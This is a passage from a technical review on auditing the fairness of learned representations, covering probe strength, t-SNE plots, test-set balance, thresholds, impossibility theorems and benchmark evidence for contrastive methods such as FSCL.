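Linear and non-linear probes often give similar results on ordinary encoders. For the cross-entropy encoder, Shen and colleagues measured leakage of 84.8% on tweets with a linear probe and 87.0% to 87.9% with eight non-linear ones. The difference can be much larger after a method has removed linear information. INLP's leakage on tweets was 68.2% in the 2021 paper, which used a linear probe, and 86.7% in the 2022 paper, which used a non-linear one, although other settings also differed.

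Linear probes can fail completely. In the earlier example, where women's vectors point north or south and men's point east or west, logistic regression predicts sex with 50% accuracy, while a small neural network can separate the sexes perfectly.

*FairSplit* is a realistic example, although it is not a contrastive method. It learns which dimensions of a vector to give to the classifier (the Fair Space) and which to withhold because they contain sensitive information. It also penalises statistical dependence between the Fair Space and $s$. The paper tests this on frozen CLIP features of celebrity photographs, with a small trainable network on top and sex as the sensitive attribute.

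A linear probe recovered sex from the full vector with a balanced accuracy of 98% to 99%, but its balanced accuracy on the Fair Space was only 50% to 64% over four tasks. A neural network with two hidden layers recovered sex from the same Fair Space in every setting, with a balanced accuracy of 89% to 97%, so the linear probe's low accuracy did not show that the information had been removed.

The classifier in these experiments is linear, so it can't use most of the information the neural network found, but a later user might choose a non-linear one. On CelebA with a ResNet-18 encoder, retraining with a non-linear classifier raised *FairSplit*'s parity gap from 18.3 to 23.1 points, still far below the 53.7 points of ordinary training with the same kind of classifier. An auditor should use probes at least as powerful as any classifier that people are likely to build on the encoder.

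In the same experiments, leakage predicted the parity gap poorly. On Adult, non-linear probes recovered sex with a balanced accuracy between 78.5% and 80.6% for all nine methods, while the methods' parity gaps ranged from 0.7 to 19.4 points.

### Why t-SNE plots are weak evidence

Park and colleagues use t-SNE plots to support FSCL, and Shen and colleagues do the same for the parity form. Each dot is a sample, coloured by sensitive group. If the colours mix, the encoder appears to have removed the attribute.

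t-SNE works from the distances between whole vectors, and an attribute can have almost no effect on these distances while remaining easy to predict. Suppose $h$ has 512 independent, normally distributed numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1 within each sex, and one of them is on average 2 higher for women. The average squared distance is 1,024 between two people of the same sex and 1,028 between a woman and a man. The sexes would look thoroughly mixed in the plot, but a linear probe could be right 84% of the time.

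*FairSplit* also includes a t-SNE plot of the Fair Space of a model that recognises smiles. For smile recognition on CLIP features, the non-linear probe recovered sex from the Fair Space with 95.9% balanced accuracy, but the plot may come from a model with a different encoder.

A t-SNE plot can suggest where to look for leakage, but measuring leakage requires a probe. Visible clusters are not reliable evidence because the picture changes with t-SNE's settings and random seed. The samples are also often small. Shen and colleagues plotted only 150 tweets per sentiment, and Park and colleagues' plot of SupCon has 50 dots per group, where a difference of 10 percentage points in an error rate corresponds to five dots.

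### Balanced and natural test sets

A balanced test set has equal numbers from every data group, while a natural one has the proportions expected in use. Changing the proportions without changing the people within each group leaves the true and false positive rates the same, but changes the accuracy, the parity gap and the overall leakage.

For example, a classifier with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% for both sexes always has an EO gap of zero. Its parity gap is zero on a balanced test set but 24 points if the base rates are 60% for one sex and 20% for the other.

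Overall leakage changes with the correlation between the label and $s$, because the label alone predicts $s$ better when that correlation is stronger. Elazar and Goldberg therefore trained and tested their probes on balanced data. Testing within each label serves the same purpose without discarding samples.

Parikh and colleagues trained models on data with equal base rates and tested them on data with increasingly different ones. The parity gap rose from 2 to 19 points for the model trained for independence overall, and from 1 to 32 points for the model trained for independence within labels. The second model's equalized odds gap stayed between 3 and 5 points. An encoder that satisfies demographic parity in one hospital may therefore violate it in another where disease rates differ.

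Gains in both fairness and accuracy on a balanced test set may not carry over to natural data. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) proves that removing sensitive information that ordinary training would have encoded harms performance when the test data have the same distribution as the training data. A balanced test set has a different distribution from skewed training data, so both measures can improve. The auditor should also report accuracy on natural data, because users will experience that accuracy.

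### One threshold or one per group

A classifier usually outputs a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. If equally qualified women score 0.1 lower than men, a single threshold of 0.5 rejects more of the women. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 for women makes the error rates equal without changing the encoder or the scores. An audit that uses a separate threshold for each group can hide a difference in error rates that will reappear if the deployed system uses a single threshold.

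The fairness comparison between DeSCon-Hard and ArcFace reverses when all ethnic groups share one threshold instead of each having its own. With separate thresholds, the standard deviation of the groups' accuracies on RFW is higher for DeSCon-Hard than for ArcFace, at 0.99 against 0.93 with the smaller encoder and 0.92 against 0.67 with the larger. With one threshold, DeSCon-Hard has lower inequality in false matches with both encoders. Linghu and colleagues strongly discourage separate thresholds because they make systems look fairer than they would be in use. The threshold may not explain the whole reversal, since the two measures also count different errors and the inequality measure depends on very few false matches.

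The parity gap can depend heavily on the threshold, even when everyone has the same one. On Adult, *FairSplit* has a parity gap of 1.0 point at a threshold of 0.5, but 19.8 points at the worst threshold. According to the paper, this is because the scores cluster in a narrow range below 0.5, where a small shift between the groups moves many people across the threshold. If the deployment threshold is uncertain, the auditor should plot the gap over the range of thresholds that users might choose.

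### How researchers choose the settings

Most methods can be tuned towards accuracy or fairness, so the rule for choosing the settings affects which method seems best. In 2022, Shen and colleagues chose the model closest to perfect accuracy and a gap of zero, using the distance

$$\sqrt{(100-\text{accuracy})^2+\text{gap}^2}$$

On tweets, this distance is 26.3 for adversarial training and 26.9 for the parity form, so adversarial training ranks higher. But the distance doesn't include leakage. Shen and colleagues had also used a trade-off score in 2021 that gives half the weight to accuracy, a quarter to the gap and a quarter to leakage. The parity form would probably rank higher under that score, because its leakage is 25 points lower.

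The distance rule may also have affected the correlation between leakage and gaps. Selection by this rule gave the parity form's contrastive terms a weight of about 0.0001 on biographies, compared with 0.02 on tweets. A rule that favored low leakage might have led to a larger weight and a different gap.

*FairSplit* instead selects the setting with the smallest parity gap among those that keep at least 95% of ordinary training's validation performance. The 95% limit is a judgement, and changing it can change which method wins. In Park and colleagues' results for attractiveness and sex, cross-entropy is 79.6% accurate, so a method needs at least 75.6% to qualify. Early-stopped group DRO reaches only 74.7%, so FSCL+ ranks ahead of it with a parity gap of 6.5 points. With a limit of 93%, group DRO would qualify and beat FSCL+ with a gap of 4.0 points.

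Plotting each method's full range of settings makes the comparison depend less on such a limit. One method is clearly better only where it has a smaller gap at the same accuracy. FSCL has no fairness weight, so it appears as a single point, which an auditor can compare with another method's curve at that accuracy.

Whatever rule the auditor uses to choose settings, they should apply it to validation data and measure the gap on a separate test set. Suppose 20 settings all have a true gap of 10 points, and the measured gaps vary around it with a standard deviation of 2 points. The smallest measured gap will typically be about 6.3 points. Each method should also get a similar number of trials, because some have many more settings to try than others.

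## When a fair encoder still gives unfair decisions

An encoder can pass an audit and still lead to unfair decisions if someone then retrains it, uses it for another task or applies it to different people. The labels it learned from may also reflect prejudice, or the gap in error between groups may be small only because everyone now gets worse predictions. Choosing better pairs does not solve any of these problems.

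### Retraining the encoder

Park and colleagues normally freeze the encoder before training the classifier. In one experiment, they left the encoder trainable during this stage and added an adversary with gradient reversal (GRL). The target was attractiveness and the sensitive attribute was sex. Each cell gives the EO gap, then the accuracy.

| Loss in the first stage | Encoder frozen in the second stage | Encoder retrained with GRL |
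|---|---|---|
| SupCon | 30.5 / 80.5 | 20.0 / 77.2 |
| FSCL+ | 6.5 / 79.1 | 20.5 / 77.8 |

Retraining made the SupCon encoder fairer but more than tripled the gap of the FSCL+ encoder. The two encoders ended up almost equally fair and accurate, so Park and colleagues conclude that the second stage replaced most of what the encoders had learned in the first.

The second stage used cross-entropy, which doesn't penalise the encoder for encoding sex and often rewards it. Suppose the vectors let a classifier recognise attractiveness correctly 80% of the time in every data group of CelebA's training set. If the vectors also revealed sex, the lowest possible cross-entropy would fall from 0.50 to 0.45. The label is more common among women, so the classifier could give it a higher probability for a woman than for a man with the same face. Training can achieve this reduction by changing the encoder's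 weights so that the vectors reveal sex. The adversary counteracts this change, but not very effectively, since cross-entropy with GRL still had a gap of 24.9 points.

The experiment doesn't separate the effects of cross-entropy and GRL, because it didn't include a run with cross-entropy alone. Cross-entropy is the more likely cause, since adding GRL reduced the gap in other experiments with cross-entropy and SupCon. Ordinary fine-tuning, which has no adversary, could therefore harm fairness even more. Likewise, in the text experiments by Chi and colleagues, raising the fairness weight narrowed the gap less when cross-entropy also trained the encoder.

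An owner who shares only an encoder's vectors keeps control of the encoder, but one who releases the weights cannot stop recipients from fine-tuning them. A recipient can keep the encoder frozen or keep the FSCL term in the loss during fine-tuning. The second option requires sensitive labels for the new data, and Park and colleagues did not test it. Any fine-tuned copy needs its own audit, because an audit of the original encoder reveals little about it.

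### One encoder for several tasks

The same frozen encoder may be fair for one task and unfair for another. In *Impossibility results for fair representations*, Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove that this is unavoidable under certain conditions. They ask whether a representation can guarantee fairness even when a malicious user may build any classifier on its vectors.

Their main theorem concerns two different tasks on the same population, where the base rates differ between the sensitive groups for at least one task. In this setting, no representation can both allow perfect accuracy on the two tasks and guarantee that every possible classifier satisfies equalized odds on both. These counts of training photographs for two of CelebA's labels show why.

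| Labels | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Big nose and bags under the eyes | 3,205 | 14,740 |
| Big nose only | 6,350 | 14,046 |
| Bags under the eyes only | 6,341 | 8,994 |
| Neither | 78,613 | 30,481 |

A representation that allows perfect accuracy at recognising both big noses and bags under the eyes must reveal both labels. A malicious user whose task is to recognise big noses can then predict a big nose for everyone with bags under their eyes. This gives a positive prediction to 34% of women and 51% of men with big noses, and to 7% of women and 23% of men without them. The EO gap, the average of these two differences between women and men, is 16.5 points. Hiding the information about bags would prevent this, but it would also make the task of recognising them impossible.

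The theorem has an exception that its proof does not cover. If the second label is the reverse of the first, one representation can serve both tasks, because equalized odds for one label is the same condition as equalized odds for its reverse.

An honest user of this representation would get fair results, because perfect predictions satisfy equalized odds. But honest users can still get unfair results if they use an encoder for a task it wasn't trained for. Suppose FSCL has reached its minimum for big noses, so the vectors contain only that label. Another user wants to recognise bags under the eyes and predicts them whenever their probability exceeds 30%. Bags appear on 47% of people with a big nose and 12% of the rest, so the classifier predicts bags for everyone with a big nose and no one else. It finds 62% of the men with bags but only 34% of the women with bags. It also wrongly flags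 32% of the men without bags and 7% of the women without them. The EO gap is 26 points, although the same vectors allow a gap of zero on the original task.

### One encoder for changing populations

An encoder that satisfies demographic parity on one population can violate it on another. Changing only the task can't cause a violation, because demographic parity doesn't depend on the task's labels. Suppose an encoder outputs 1 for 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men. For the next job, 60 women and 60 men apply, and the encoder outputs 1 for 50 of the women and 10 of the men. A classifier that accepts everyone with a 1 now accepts 83% of the women and 17% of the men.

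Lechner and colleagues prove that such a population exists for every classifier that doesn't treat everybody the same. They prove a similar result for equalized odds, where the gap can reach at least 50 points unless the classifier is always right or always wrong. Equalized odds still holds if the size of each data group changes, but it may not hold if different members of the group apply. For example, most of the qualified women who apply may be ones the classifier accepts, while most of the qualified men who apply are ones it rejects.

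One of the paper's illustrations is misleading. It describes a training set with 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, and a bank branch with 80 applicants from the first group and 37 from the second. The change in group proportions does no harm by itself, because a classifier that accepts 30% of each group still does so at the branch if the applicants are typical of their groups.

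The theorems also cover every possible population, including contrived ones, so they don't predict how large the gap will be after an ordinary change in applicants. They do show that an encoder certified as fair for one use can't be guaranteed fair for another without further tests.

### Guarantees with stated assumptions

These results do not rule out the method by Luo and colleagues, which tests an encoder on held-out people and returns it only if it passes. The method limits the demographic parity gap for all classifiers and all tasks, but its guarantee is narrower because it covers only people from the same distribution as the data. Lechner and colleagues accept that such a guarantee is possible when the designer knows that distribution.

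The user sets a maximum gap and a maximum probability that the method returns an encoder exceeding it. On Adult, Luo and colleagues tried limits between 4 and 16 points, set the probability to 10% and trained on 20 different samples for each limit. The method stayed within the limit at least 90% of the time and returned an encoder at least 90% of the time. An earlier method, FARE (unrelated to the attention method of that name), also gives bounds for unseen people, but these were often several times larger than the limits Luo and colleagues wanted to enforce.

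The guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- All samples, including future ones, are independent draws from one distribution. The labels may change, but the guarantee does not cover changes in people's features or sensitive attributes.
- The held-out sample is large enough for the confidence interval to be accurate.
- The adversary finds the largest possible gap.

The sample size also determines which limits are realistic. With 1,000 women and 1,000 men in the held-out data, and an adversary that predicts "woman" about half the time, a 90% confidence interval extends 3.7 points on either side of the measured gap. An encoder therefore passes an 8-point limit only if its measured gap is at most 4.3 points.

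FSCL would often fail this test because it is designed for equalized odds. In the *FairViT* rerun on attractiveness, the classifier trained with FSCL+ had a parity gap of 26 points, so its encoder could not satisfy any limit below that. Luo and colleagues describe a version for equalized odds that runs the test separately within each target label. This version requires the task's labels, and its guarantee covers only that task, not unknown ones.

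### Labels that record prejudice

FSCL treats the target labels as correct. If the labels reflect prejudice, the encoder learns it, and an audit that uses the same labels will not detect it.

Suppose 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men are qualified for a job, but the people who label the data wrongly reject 20 of the qualified men. FSCL pulls the representation of each of these 20 men towards those of everyone else with a negative label. It pushes his representation away only from those of the 30 men with a positive label, even though they are equally qualified and should have representations similar to his. FSCL+ changes the weights of the data groups but still pushes him away from these 30 men.

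If the encoder learns these labels perfectly, its EO gap is zero when measured against the labels. But the classifier accepts all the qualified women and only 60% of the qualified men, so the gap is 20 points when measured against their real qualifications. A demographic parity check would show that the classifier accepts 50% of the women and 30% of the men, but it would show the same figures if fewer men were qualified. To tell the difference, an auditor needs evidence that the original labellers didn't influence, such as later job performance or a second opinion from people who don't know the applicant's sex.

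CelebA's attractiveness label can't be checked against an outside standard, and women may receive it more often partly because of how the labellers judge each sex. An EO gap of 6.5 points on this label means that the classifier reproduces the labellers' opinions almost equally well for women and men, but not that those opinions were fair.

Other methods that equalise features between groups have the same weakness. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tests models that outline objects in images. The models were trained on outlines that were too small for some groups, and they learned to draw outlines that were too small. On face images, adversarial training and feature alignment, which matches the groups' features, gave little or no improvement. At the highest level of label bias, overlap with the true outlines still differed between groups by about 12 percentage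 points, as with ordinary training. Checking the model against clean labels showed the bias and its direction much more clearly, but practitioners rarely have clean labels. Because the experiments involve outlining rather than classification, they support the argument about FSCL only indirectly.

### Categories that leave people out

The sensitive labels can also be too crude. CelebA has one yes-or-no attribute for being male, and Park and colleagues reduce ethnicity in UTK Face to Caucasian and "others". With only two values for sex, a non-binary person is either put in the wrong group or left out of the data, and an audit can't report an error rate for non-binary people.

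A broad category can hide large differences between the groups within it. Suppose "others" consists of two ethnic groups of 100 people, where 80 people in the first group and 20 in the second have $y=1$. If a classifier recognises 90% of the first group's positives and 50% of the second's, it recognises 82 of the category's 100 positives. If it also recognises 82% of Caucasians with $y=1$, the audit shows no difference in true positive rates, even though the classifier misses half the positives in the second group.

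FSCL can even encourage the encoder to tell these two ethnic groups apart. For someone in the first group with $y=1$, 80% of the positives within the category come from that group, but only 20% of the negatives do. Encoding ethnic group therefore helps separate positives from negatives, as encoding sex does under SupCon.

Finer categories would avoid this but leave fewer people in each data group. In Park and colleagues' most unbalanced UTK Face training set, 1,000 of the 10,000 photographs show men from the "others" category. If these men belonged to four ethnic groups of equal size, a batch of 128 photographs would contain about three from each, and 4% of batches would contain none from a given group. Splitting each ethnic group into two equal age bands would raise that share to about 20%. This problem already arises in CelebA with only two sexes and two age groups, the setting where FSCL+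 leaves its largest gap.

An auditor can use finer categories than those used in training, because an audit needs no negatives. If the auditor finds a badly served group this way, it may be worth giving that group its own category in training and paying to collect more photographs of its members.

### Who loses accuracy

A gap between groups can close because the worse-served group gets better predictions or because the better-served group gets worse ones. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call the second case levelling down. They are mainly concerned with harm that does not help the disadvantaged group. Suppose a cancer test finds 90% of cancers in men and 70% in women. Lowering the rate for men to 70% makes the rates equal, but the test then misses 20 more cancers for every 100 men with the disease and helps no women.

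Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that equalising error rates by making a model less accurate for the better-served group is rarely justified. It harms people arbitrarily where good performance has value in itself, as in medicine, and it doesn't help disadvantaged people, which is the usual reason for working on fairness. A defender of equal error rates could reply that some losses are unavoidable, because the model's accuracy for the better-served group may depend on a shortcut that harms others. Mittelstadt and colleagues distinguish such losses from the ones they object to.

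The results for attractiveness on CelebA look more like the removal of a shortcut. Park and colleagues do not report each data group's accuracy, but their averages allow a rough estimate. This estimate assumes that the test set has the same proportions as the training set, that the two common data groups (women labelled attractive and men not labelled attractive) have equal accuracy, and that the two rarer groups do too.

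| Data groups | Share of people | SupCon | FSCL+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive women and men not labelled attractive | 70% | 89.7 | 81.1 |
| Attractive men and women not labelled attractive | 30% | 59.2 | 74.6 |

On this estimate, accuracy rises 15 points for the rarer groups and falls 9 points for the common groups. Overall accuracy falls slightly because the common groups are larger. Each sex contains one group that gains and one that loses, so comparing overall accuracy for women and men would hide most of the change.

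### Independent evidence from 2026

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) provide direct evidence in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*. Their benchmark, NH-Fair, compares FSCL and other fairness methods with carefully tuned ordinary training on seven image datasets. They tuned each method's settings on each dataset, including the optimiser and learning rate, and averaged the results over five runs.

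The table shows the change from ordinary training to FSCL. Performance is AUROC in per cent for the two skin datasets and accuracy for the others. The benchmark gives the worse-served group's performance and the difference between the groups, from which the better-served group's performance can be calculated. Its equalized odds measure is the difference between the groups in the rate of correct recognition, averaged over the target labels. This equals the EO gap when there are two labels.

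| Dataset and target | Sensitive attribute | Worse-served group | Better-served group | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, wavy hair | Sex | 83.8 → 82.6 | 90.5 → 89.9 | 18.1 → 14.6 |
| UTK Face, sex | Race | 91.8 → 92.6 | 94.0 → 94.7 | 2.4 → 2.6 |
| FairFace, race | Sex | 66.3 → 64.6 | 67.2 → 66.3 | 3.8 → 3.0 |
| Facet, visible face | Sex | 64.3 → 65.0 | 68.6 → 68.6 | 3.5 → 3.5 |
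| HAM10000, malignant lesion | Age | 84.7 → 85.9 | 88.8 → 89.6 | 13.2 → 15.4 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, malignant condition | Skin type | 88.4 → 89.8 | 91.3 → 92.0 | 5.1 → 2.6 |
| Waterbirds, bird type | Background | 84.2 → 86.3 | 87.1 → 87.4 | 33.5 → 10.0 |

On CelebA and FairFace, FSCL narrowed the equalized odds gap, but both sexes lost accuracy. Some data groups may still have gained, because each sex's accuracy averages over several labels. On the other five datasets, the worse-served group improved and the better-served group did not lose. The benchmark's own count on the test data is slightly less favourable, with both groups gaining on four datasets, the worse-served group gaining while the other lost on one, and both losing on two.

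By far the largest improvement in equalized odds is on Waterbirds, a dataset of photographs that combine birds with land or water backgrounds and involve no sensitive groups of people. On the other datasets, FSCL never narrows the equalized odds gap by more than 3.5 points. Tan, Hu and Zhang warn that correlations like the one between bird and background may be easier to remove than differences between social groups, since many methods do well on Waterbirds and worse elsewhere.

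These gains are much smaller than the fall from 30.5 to 6.5 that Park and colleagues report for attractiveness. The tasks differ, and ordinary training was better tuned here. NH-Fair also chooses each method's settings by its accuracy on the two groups, so it may have passed over versions of FSCL with a smaller equalized odds gap but lower accuracy.

RandAugment, which trains on randomly altered images and needs no sensitive labels, did better by the benchmark's standard, improving performance for both groups on all seven datasets. However, the better-served group gained more on five of them, which widened the difference between the groups. On CelebA, the equalized odds gap was 18.3 points, no better than with ordinary training.

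The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is also less independent than it looks. Tan and Zhang worked on both the 2025 comparison of FSCL+ on faces and medical images and the 2026 comparison, and *SHaSaM* repeats the original FSCL+ figures. The two comparisons disagree on skin lesions with age as the sensitive attribute. FSCL+ lowered the AUROC of the worse-served group by more than 4 points in 2025, while FSCL raised it by about 1 point in 2026. Differences in tuning, data or the version of the loss could explain this. NH-Fair includes no other contrastive method, so the reversed loss and the methods without target labels have no comparable independent test.

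### Minimum rates for each group

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality as the goal with a minimum rate for every group. In the cancer example, a minimum of 85% would require the test to find more cancers in women, while the rate for men would stay at 90%. The rates would still differ by 5 points, but no one would miss a diagnosis just to make the rates equal. The test might have to flag more healthy women to reach the minimum, so the hospital would also need a limit on false positives.

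A practitioner can apply the same rule to FSCL by requiring each group to do at least as well as it does under ordinary training. On NH-Fair's average figures, FSCL would fail this rule for wavy hair on CelebA and for race on FairFace, although it narrowed the equalized odds gap on both. It would pass for skin lesions on HAM10000, where both age groups did better but the equalized odds gap widened by 2 points.
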